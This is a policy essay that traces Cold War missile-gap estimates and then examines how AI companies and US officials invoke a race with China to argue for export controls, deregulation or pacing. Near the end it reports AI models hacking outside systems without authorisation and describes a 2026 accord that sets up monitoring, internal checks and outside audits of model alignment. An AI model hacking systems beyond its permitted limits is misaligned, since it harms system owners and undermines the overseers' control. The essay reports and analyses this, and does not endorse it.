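In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In December American intelligence agencies reported that Soviet missile work had "an extremely high priority" and was perhaps a crash programme. They thought Moscow could have up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, but it had only four by then.

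The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country had "organized the mass production" of such missiles. That June a CIA paper accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975). But the Soviets were testing more slowly than a panel of outside experts had expected. The panel had predicted 20 to 30 further tests by July 1959, and by August there had been only 15. It concluded that the programme's pace was "deliberate", which ruled out a crash effort. The panel reached this conclusion even though its members included executives of American weapons companies and generals who ran American missile programmes, all of whom stood to gain from a higher estimate of the threat.

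The agencies drew opposite conclusions from the slow pace of Soviet missile tests. The CIA, the Army and the Navy took it as a sign of technical trouble, while the Air Force thought the missile already worked so well that the Soviets had moved on to deploying it. They also disagreed about launch sites. By April 1960 a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected sites and confirmed only one, the test range. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and there was no trace of them. The Air Force replied that the intelligence agencies were missing the evidence. This was possible, since U-2 pilots had not photographed large parts of the country. But if no number of tests and no result from the search for sites could count against the threat, the evidence no longer had much influence on the estimate.

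By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a forecast. The Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 700 ICBMs in mid-1963, the director of the CIA expected 400, and the Army and Navy expected 200. The agencies added 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter judged "supported the short-term interests of the individual services". The Air Force owned most of the weapons that a missile gap would justify. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so a low estimate suited them. Their estimate was still the closest to the actual number, 91, so rejecting every estimate that served its author would have meant rejecting the most accurate one.

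Politicians had their own reasons to believe in the gap. The senators who backed the Air Force's public warnings included Lyndon Johnson, Stuart Symington and John F. Kennedy, all of whom sought the presidency in 1960, and Kennedy made the gap a theme of his campaign. At a hearing that January, Johnson asked why the "yardstick" for the threat had changed. The defence secretary had explained that analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what the Soviets could build. To the senators, the administration seemed to be making the threat disappear by redefining it.

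Their suspicion had some basis, because factories are easier to observe than plans, and plans can change. The estimators leaned towards the worst plausible case because they believed that an underestimate might bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean spending too much on defense. But the most a country could build is a poor guide to what it will build. Overestimates also had large consequences, including hundreds of extra missiles and the reactions of a rival who could see them.

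New evidence eventually ended the argument, but secrecy and bad luck delayed that evidence. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose targets included two suspected missile bases. In August the United States recovered its first usable satellite photographs, and over the following year the pictures improved and covered far more ground. In May 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM programme was practically non-existent. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and hard to handle, so the Soviets had decided to wait for a better one.

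On 21 September 1961 the agencies issued a new estimate, reprinted as the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). They now put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers and expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963, which proved about right. The Air Force alone estimated about 50 launchers, arguing in part that Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability".

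That is close to Kaufmann's circle. The Air Force's numbers in 1961 were much less wrong than those of all the agencies together in 1957, but its position is the better example of threat inflation because it had seen the photographs by September 1961. The analysts in 1957 had seen a working missile and a satellite and knew almost nothing else.

The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The missile gap can't fully explain the deployment, though, because the administration settled on 1,000 only after the gap had vanished. By then, as with the Manhattan Project, the programme had other supporters and other reasons behind it.

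### The years of low estimates

After 1961 the forecasts were too low instead of too high. The table uses figures from Parkinson and Potter, Garthoff and the State Department to compare forecasts of Soviet ICBMs on launchers with later counts. The main forecast for August 1960 is the CIA director's because the agencies did not agree on one.

| Date of forecast | Forecast for | Main forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual number |
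|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1961 | up to 500 | – | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 91 |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | 250 | 91 |
| October 1964 | mid-1970 | 400–700 | 600–900 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | mid-1976 | 800–1,200 | – | 1,601 |

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made this reversal famous in 1974 by comparing the forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress since the early 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Most of the forecasts had been too low. His finding contradicted many critics of defence spending, who believed that the United States habitually exaggerated Soviet plans, built weapons to match the exaggeration, and so drove the arms race.

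Garthoff, who has little patience with Cold War alarmism, confirms that the estimates of 1963 to 1968 were too low. Analysts assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack and would be content with fewer than the Americans had. He finds this hard to understand, since the United States also claimed to want only deterrence while building more than 1,000 missiles. Perhaps the embarrassment of the missile gap had made analysts wary of predicting large numbers, but the estimates alone can't confirm this. Even the Air Force's 1964 estimate was far too low, though the Air Force still had an interest in portraying the threat as large.

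Wohlstetter's evidence is weaker against the critics' broader claim. His comparison starts after the missile gap, which leaves out the largest overestimates. It also counts missiles and bombers rather than warheads, although from 1970 the United States was fitting its missiles with several warheads each. In 1980, long after the Soviet Union had passed the United States in launchers, the United States still led in warheads, by about 9,200 to 6,000.

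But he was right that an estimate can't be assumed too high just because it is official. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues that U.S. leaders "serially exaggerate" threats because American power lets the country pursue ambitious aims abroad. The country was at least as powerful in 1964 as in 1957, so power alone can't explain why the forecasts fell so far short.

### Team B

By the mid-1970s, critics were using the low forecasts against the CIA. Members of a board that advised the president on intelligence thought the agency was too complacent about Soviet missiles. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outside experts review the secret evidence and write a rival assessment. Two of the three panels dealt with technical questions, and they worked fairly smoothly and made useful suggestions. The third, which dealt with Soviet objectives, is the one remembered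 as "Team B."

The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led Team B, and Nitze, of NSC-68, was one of its advisers. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) explains that the organisers deliberately picked people "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat, to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the CIA thought. Team B made that case in twelve weeks, but a lawyer can usually make a good case whether or not it is true.

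Team B's central charge was that CIA analysts were mirror-imaging, assuming that Soviet leaders saw nuclear war as Americans did, as mutual suicide. Team B wrote that those leaders were preparing to fight and win such a war. Given the record of the 1960s, this suspicion was reasonable. The CIA had also just doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending, which Team B could cite in support. But the revision mostly meant that Soviet factories were less efficient than the CIA had supposed, and not that the Soviets had more missiles.

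The method's weakness is clearest in the passage on submarines. American missile submarines were safe because the Soviets could not find them. Team B knew of extensive Soviet research into ways of detecting submarines other than by sound, but had no evidence that any such system was in use. It found this absence "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might have deployed some already. The Air Force had argued in much the same way about launch sites 16 years before. An analyst who reasons like this should be able to say what he would expect to see if the system did not exist, even though a lack of evidence sometimes does mean that someone is hiding something, and the Soviets were good at hiding things.

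Team B also forecast that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. It did not expect the civilian economy to limit the Soviet build-up, although Soviet leaders had just reined in military spending and would keep it in check for nine years. Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the CIA were wrong.

The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) that outside review was a legitimate idea and that some of Team B's criticisms were valid. But it found that the organisers had "predetermined" the result by choosing members who shared one opinion. The committee also faulted the CIA for sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous and articulate opponents. It declined to say who was right about the Soviet Union, which nobody could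 yet prove.

Someone leaked Team B's conclusions to the press almost at once, which helped the opponents of arms control and of better relations with Moscow. The effect on what the country built is harder to establish. Official estimates changed little. *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considers whether the exercise contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s. It may well have, since several members and advisers later served under President Reagan, but Reagan had many other reasons to want a build-up, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

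Team B expected the danger to peak around 1980 to 1983. Earlier forecasts had set similar dates, which had since passed. The CIA expected in November 1950 that Soviet strength would peak in 1952, NSC-68 chose 1954, and the Air Force warned in December 1960 of a critical 24 months. Each time, the peak was a few years away, close enough to justify action but too far off for anyone to check. The Air Force's 24 months did include the Cuban missile crisis, the most dangerous moment of the Cold War. But Garthoff traces that crisis to Soviet weakness in long-range missiles, which missiles in Cuba would have partly remedied, and it ended with Moscow backing down.

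### From missiles to models

Much of this carries over to AI. Someone who estimates a rival's progress still has to guess what the rival wants, and an American who expects the Chinese government to race for superintelligence because he would do so may be mirror-imaging. A developer can also bluff by publishing a high score from a model that was trained on the test, much as the Soviet Union made its bomber fleet look larger by flying the same ten planes past the reviewing stand twice.

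The estimators were wrong in 1949 because they thought a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviet Union back, and they missed what it had gained through spies. People who expect a shortage of advanced chips to hold China back are making the same kind of argument. They may be right, but they should allow for stolen or copied models, and for engineers who learn to manage with fewer advanced chips.

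AI capabilities are harder for outsiders to assess than ICBM numbers were. An ICBM base of that era was a large building site that took about two years to finish, and a satellite could photograph it throughout. Satellites can also photograph data centres, and analysts can estimate how many chips they hold, but no photograph shows what a model can do. A developer can also deploy a model by copying files, without needing half a million construction workers.

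AI is in one respect easier to study than Soviet missiles were. The CIA could not test-launch a Soviet missile, but anyone can download and test a model that a Chinese developer has released. These tests show only the minimum that the rival can do, because the developer may have a stronger model it has not released. A worried official can assume that the unreleased model is as capable as he fears, much as the Air Force once assumed that there were missiles in the parts of the Soviet Union that the U-2 had not covered.

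AI competitors may also have less time to find out that a threat estimate is wrong. The bomber gap lasted about three years and the missile gap nearly four, and officials made expensive decisions before reconnaissance photographs corrected either estimate. Bombers and missiles took years to build, so the government could still cancel or shrink some orders. AI developers replace their best models within months, and nobody can recall a model once its files are public.

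## How AI companies use the argument

During the missile gap, the US Air Force both estimated the Soviet threat and asked for the weapons to meet it. AI companies have a similar double role in Washington. They understand the technology better than most officials, and most of what they recommend for countering China would also help their business. *When the Chips are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, 2026) traces how the companies have used the argument, and Liu retells much of that history in *Transformer*.

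### What companies have asked for since 2017

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to a *New Yorker* report that Liu cites. The published goal of leading in AI did not amount to a crash programme to build AGI.

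Mark Zuckerberg wanted lighter regulation when he testified to the Senate in 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He described a commercial danger, calling Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and saying that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had been courting the Chinese government. His new view suited Facebook, though the company's failure to enter China may have changed his mind.

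Companies that sell to the military used the argument to call for a bigger military budget for AI. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Palantir's Alex Karp gave similar warnings. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The warnings may have helped, but the Pentagon was already worried about China. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military.

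In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used the argument against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The firm paid for a website that warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, had written in an essay against safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI" was Chinese global dominance.

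This was the weakest use of the argument so far. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the leading developers had already promised to test such models, so the tests would probably have reduced their lead only slightly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but mainly because it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people would use them. The veto is therefore poor evidence that the warning about China worked.

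When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI sent a submission that mentioned China more than 30 times by Liu's count, including at least once in every policy proposal. The count means little by itself, since the administration had asked how to keep America dominant in AI and anyone who answered would name the main rival. The range of requests is more revealing, because OpenAI cited China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

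The threat supports some of these requests better than others. Data centres provide computing power, which clearly affects who has the best models. Copyright could matter too, if Chinese developers train on books that American developers may not use. But Congress could let developers use the books and require them to pay the authors, so the threat doesn't justify leaving authors unpaid. Government use of AI has the least to do with which country builds the best model, although it brings in many customers.

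Companies also made the argument to voters. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, warned that "a patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would give China a chance to surge ahead. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs for state politics.

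Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks that talk of China hides the real race to AGI, which is between companies headquartered mostly in the United States "and is being run against each other" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). If he is right, an agreement among a few American companies would remove much of the pressure to hurry. The size of the effect would depend on how closely Chinese developers follow them, and American companies disagree about how to respond to those developers.

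### One premise, opposite requests

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper published in May about who will lead in AI in 2028, makes the fullest corporate case for restricting China. Nvidia argues for selling to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended that position in December in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee. Both companies argue from the premise that the United States must stay ahead.

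| Step | Anthropic | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Why the lead matters | The Chinese Communist Party could use powerful AI for repression and military advantage | National security and prosperity depend on winning |
| What counts as winning | Having the most capable models, by 12 to 24 months | Having the world's AI run on American technology |
| What chips do | Chinese developers lack them, and this holds their models back | Chinese customers who buy them stay dependent on America |
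| What happens otherwise | China catches up with the help of American chips | Huawei gets a protected market and China becomes self-reliant |
| Request | Tighter controls | Permitted sales, with Americans first in line for the best chips |

EconoTimes reports Huang's warning about Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, in *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Each company's conclusion suits its business. Nvidia would sell more chips, while Anthropic would face weaker Chinese competitors and might find it easier to buy chips.

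Huang and Anthropic disagree about facts as well as interests. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Goujon and Reynolds trace the dispute to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. If this will soon give the leader a decisive advantage, computing power over the next few years matters far more than whether China can make its own chips in 2035. If it arrives gradually and nobody wins outright, a long-term hold on the Chinese market is worth more. Huang plays down the importance of self-improvement, while Anthropic expects it to speed up progress sharply.

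Goujon and Reynolds also estimate what each approach would do to the American lead in computing power. Strict enforcement, with no more licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, would double the lead in 2027, from six times China's computing power to twelve. A more transactional policy, under which Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers, would give a lead of seven times in 2027. By 2030 much would depend on how well China learns to make its own chips:

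| American lead in 2030 | Chinese chipmaking stays weak | Chinese chipmaking grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns. Huang could reply that controls would make Chinese chipmaking grow. But even if he is completely right, and strict controls lead to fast growth that a transactional policy would prevent, the American lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, and strict controls still give the larger lead in 2027. To win the argument, he would have to show that Chinese dependence is valuable in itself or that the comparison favors the transactional policy after 2030. However, these are one firm's projections, and renting out chips is not quite the policy Nvidia wants.

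Anthropic points out that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the US export controls, which suggests that it wants self-reliance whatever Washington does. It also cites Chinese executives who name the shortage of computing power as a chief obstacle. But Anthropic says only that an American lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible", and only if the government stops smuggling, the renting of chips abroad and distillation. It also says that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent safety measures. A longer lead would ease that pressure from China, but American companies would still be racing one another.

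In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the speed of AI progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) asks for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he now argues that America's lead over China lets it slow down. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Sam Altman asked senators in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". He later responded favourably to Amodei's proposal.

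People have used the same premise to argue for selling chips, withholding them, relaxing rules and imposing speed limits, so accepting it does little to narrow the choice of policy.

### How the argument reaches policy

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave the AI industry an early and unusually direct way to advise the government. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, led it. The other commissioners included the chief executive of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business, and senior researchers from Microsoft and Google. In 2021 the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI and work more closely with commercial AI suppliers, which included several of the commissioners' companies.

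It also recommended tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, which would do little to increase a cloud company's sales. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chips and equipment in October 2022. By then, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the worry that anyone might misuse advanced AI had narrowed to China.

Many of the people who wrote the recommendations also carried them out. Jason Matheny, a member of the commission, later worked in the White House, as did Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, both from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. A *WIRED* report that Liu cites traces the 2022 controls largely to this small group. Chhabra then joined Anthropic. In testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) said that the Biden administration, in which he had served, had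 not acted decisively or quickly enough to protect America's lead.

President Trump's appointees came from a different part of the industry and favoured different policies. David Sacks, his first AI adviser, had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios a managing director at Scale AI. Sacks defined victory much as Huang does, as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". In December 2025, the Trump administration began to allow sales of H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 25% of the revenue (Pensalwar, 2026, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*).

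Political spending helps companies get a hearing, but its effect is easy to exaggerate. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman and Karp personally. These eight donations made up about 3% of the $239 million the fund raised. The super PACs spent much more, yet the Democrats swept the November 2026 midterms, and their leaders called the result a rebuke to, among other things, an overly powerful technology lobby.

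Philanthropists have also paid for advice about China. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded Chhabra and Buchanan's think tank and fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices. The foundation did not sell chips, but it had close links with Anthropic. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also the main funder of Transformer, as Liu discloses.

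Nvidia's recent troubles show that a company can influence the government, but only to a degree. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the department. But in November the department also issued a rule that stops Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of boosting profits for years by "putting America's national security at risk", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

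All these routes work better on people who have no independent knowledge of China. The officials who heard Altman in 2017 worked in intelligence and could look into his claim. A member of Congress who hears about a Chinese crash programme usually can't, and may have to rely on advisers whose employers or funders have a view on the issue. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned in Transformer that policymakers may work from an increasingly unrealistic picture of China's priorities. Liu cites the AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national plan for AI, which never mentions AGI. Some people in China may still be trying to build AGI, but a senator voting on a bill about a race to AGI should know that the plan doesn't mention it.

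### In the companies' defence

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the literature, found critics who argue that the AI race story exaggerates China's abilities and promotes commercial interests. The second charge is easier to prove, but companies have a fair answer to part of it.

Some of the people who make the argument believed it before AI companies hired them. Chhabra worked to restrict China's access to chips while he was in government, so he didn't get this view from working at Anthropic. Anthropic may have hired him partly because he already held it. A company that hires this way can end up with a policy team of people who are sincere but aren't a representative sample of informed opinion, because their views all suit the company.

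Anthropic has also accepted disadvantages that a company using the argument only for strategic gain would avoid. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies that are majority-owned from China, wherever they operate, and Chhabra said it was the only frontier developer to have done so. Amodei wants binding federal rules that let states go further, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission.

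The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the three chip-control bills that Amodei backs but is less impressed by the claim of sacrifice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown can benefit the company in the lead, but it is less obvious how it would benefit Altman and Elon Musk, who both welcomed the proposal, unless they expected the rules to hold back newcomers as well.

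Nvidia would profit from looser chip controls and Anthropic from tighter ones, so commercial interest can't settle which company is right. Those interests are more useful for identifying what to check. For Nvidia, the question is whether Chinese customers who buy American chips remain dependent on them. For Anthropic, the questions are whether the government can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months and whether American developers would use any of that time for safety work.

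## How governments use the argument

Governments both hear appeals to necessity and make them. An official may hear from a company or an adviser that China is about to pull ahead, accept the claim, and repeat it to a legislature or to voters. On 21 May 2026 this happened within a few hours. David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI adviser, phoned Trump that morning to object to an AI order Trump was due to sign that afternoon. Trump called off the signing and told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

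### American measures in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, a commission asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. It wanted the government to give AI and cloud companies multiyear contracts and AI the highest priority in defence supply. Congress did not create the programme. A year later, Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI, not to reach AGI before China.

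Vice President JD Vance made the argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts. He wanted allies to regulate less and to avoid partnerships with such regimes. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing statement. The European Union kept its AI law, though the European Commission later proposed to delay parts of it. Vance's first warning was about an economic harm, which would help a hostile army only if the rules in question slowed down the AI that matters for defence.

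The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, is titled *Winning the Race*. Trump had ordered it in January, with the stated aim to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The plan recommended fewer federal rules, faster permits for data centres, and less federal AI money for states whose AI laws it considered burdensome. Trump signed three related orders the day it was released, including one on permits. But the plan also recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks, so the administration evidently thought some testing was compatible with winning.

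The most ambitious attempt at deregulation was a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House passed in May 2025. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump sought part of the same result through an executive order on overriding state AI laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* mentions that order as a forerunner of later measures.

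The ban was poorly suited to the threat, because many of the laws it would have suspended cover things like deepfakes or automated hiring, which have little to do with how fast anyone can train a frontier model. Companies reasonably complained about having to comply with fifty different sets of rules, but the House bill didn't include the single federal standard that would have solved that problem.

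Congress did not fund the crash programme or pass the ban. This is some evidence that mentioning China is not always enough to get a policy adopted in Washington. The argument has worked better on the president, who can act on it without Congress.

### The order that Trump postponed

The order that Sacks objected to grew out of a scare about cybersecurity. Anthropic's model Mythos was very good at finding flaws in software, and in April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell urgently called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. Binkley and O'Brien (2026) report in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* that this led some of Trump's allies to look for ways to get such models to trusted security experts first.

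Officials drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days before releasing it. The draft expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. Sacks reportedly told Trump that a voluntary review could still become a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

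Trump gave reporters much the same reason, saying that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to endanger that lead. One source instead told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation", and some of the people who spoke to the trade publication Nextgov said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony (Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026)). These explanations could all be true, and none of them establishes whether a 90-day review would have harmed the American lead.

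It might have. In April Bessent had put that lead at just three to six months, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026), and ninety days is between half and all of that. But the wait applied only to release, so a company could have kept training its next model while officials tested the last one. Each model would have reached customers up to three months late, and the delays would not have added up from one model to the next, except to the extent that a company needs the income from one model to build another. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a company taking part would release later than one that stayed out, but the company that stayed out could just as well be American.

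On 2 June, twelve days after the postponement, Trump signed an order nearly identical to the draft (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The main change gave the government up to 30 days of access instead of 90. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), still rules out mandatory licensing and attributes the American lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

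If Sacks was right that any voluntary review tends to turn into licensing, Trump should have refused to sign the order with a 30-day review as well as the one with a 90-day review. If the real problem was the length, Trump's advisers could have proposed a shorter review in May without saying that the whole order endangered the US lead. In that case, the appeal to necessity was a bargaining position that shortened the review by 60 days.

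### "Whoever wins AI wins"

By September the question was whether to slow down AI itself. Early that month, Bessent said at an event held by the conservative news site Breitbart that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)). Amodei then proposed slowing down, and other chief executives welcomed the proposal.

Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", and he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The first remark leaves out what the winner would gain and how the loser would suffer. In the second, he dismisses the dangers of AI itself. If AI poses no serious risk, even a small chance of losing to China justifies speed, without anyone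 having to estimate either risk.

Mike Johnson came closer to a full argument against a moratorium. He said losing the edge over China would have "serious national security implications for every American family" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). He also wanted independent auditors and more transparency from developers, but he expected the companies to regulate themselves, saying "If they want to slow it down, they should." Sacks likewise told the chief executives that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it".

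This is hard to reconcile with the threat. If the leading American companies slowed down by agreement, the United States would lose as much ground to China as if Congress had required it. Johnson and Sacks could reply that companies can drop a voluntary slowdown the day a Chinese rival catches up, while Congress takes months to repeal a law. That is a fair objection to a rigid moratorium, but a law can contain an exit clause. It seems more likely that they either objected mainly to government compulsion or didn't expect the companies to slow down at all.

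Bessent drew different conclusions from the same fear of China. On 15 September he told Congress that Chinese companies were copying closed American models through distillation, so the US needed more open-source models of its own (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). A week later he refused to let the government act as a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). His position suggests that someone can believe losing the race would be the end of everything and still want companies to pay for the harm they do.

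Congress passed no moratorium. Instead, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

1. controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during both training and deployment;
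2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The signatories also agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duty. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves. The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Three of the four layers are inside the company, so much depends on the outside auditor, which has no power to stop a release.

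The accord goes further than Trump's remarks in Ireland. In it, the companies promised to make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. There would be little reason to seek that promise if such warnings concerned things that won't happen.

### Whether deregulation makes a country safer

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines whether cutting safety rules would give a country the security that officials promise, leaving aside whether "race" is a good description. He calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". He argues that it can work only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

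He cites the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models as evidence against a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times China's computing power. The gap on a widely used knowledge test fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 within a year. The test result is weaker evidence than it looks, because any gap must shrink as both sides approach full marks. The votes have no such ceiling, but they measure which answers people like, not which model is more useful to an army or a laboratory.

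If rivals catch up within months, a delay of a few months could use up the whole lead. But a lead that short is also worth little unless its holder can do something decisive with it in that time. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. People who expect recursive self-improvement think it would, so his evidence about past models is least useful against the people who fear China's progress most.

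His argument that safety rules need not slow anyone down has a different weakness. He cites Britain's "regulatory sandbox", in which financial firms tested new products under supervision and were authorised 40% faster, and the American drug regulator, whose median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. Both are good examples of effective regulation, but they compare fast regulation with slow regulation, while advocates of deregulation want to compare regulation with none. Drug companies would presumably sell their products sooner if they needed no approval. The United States accepts the delay because reviewing drugs prevents harm, and preventing harm would be a better defence of AI rules as well.

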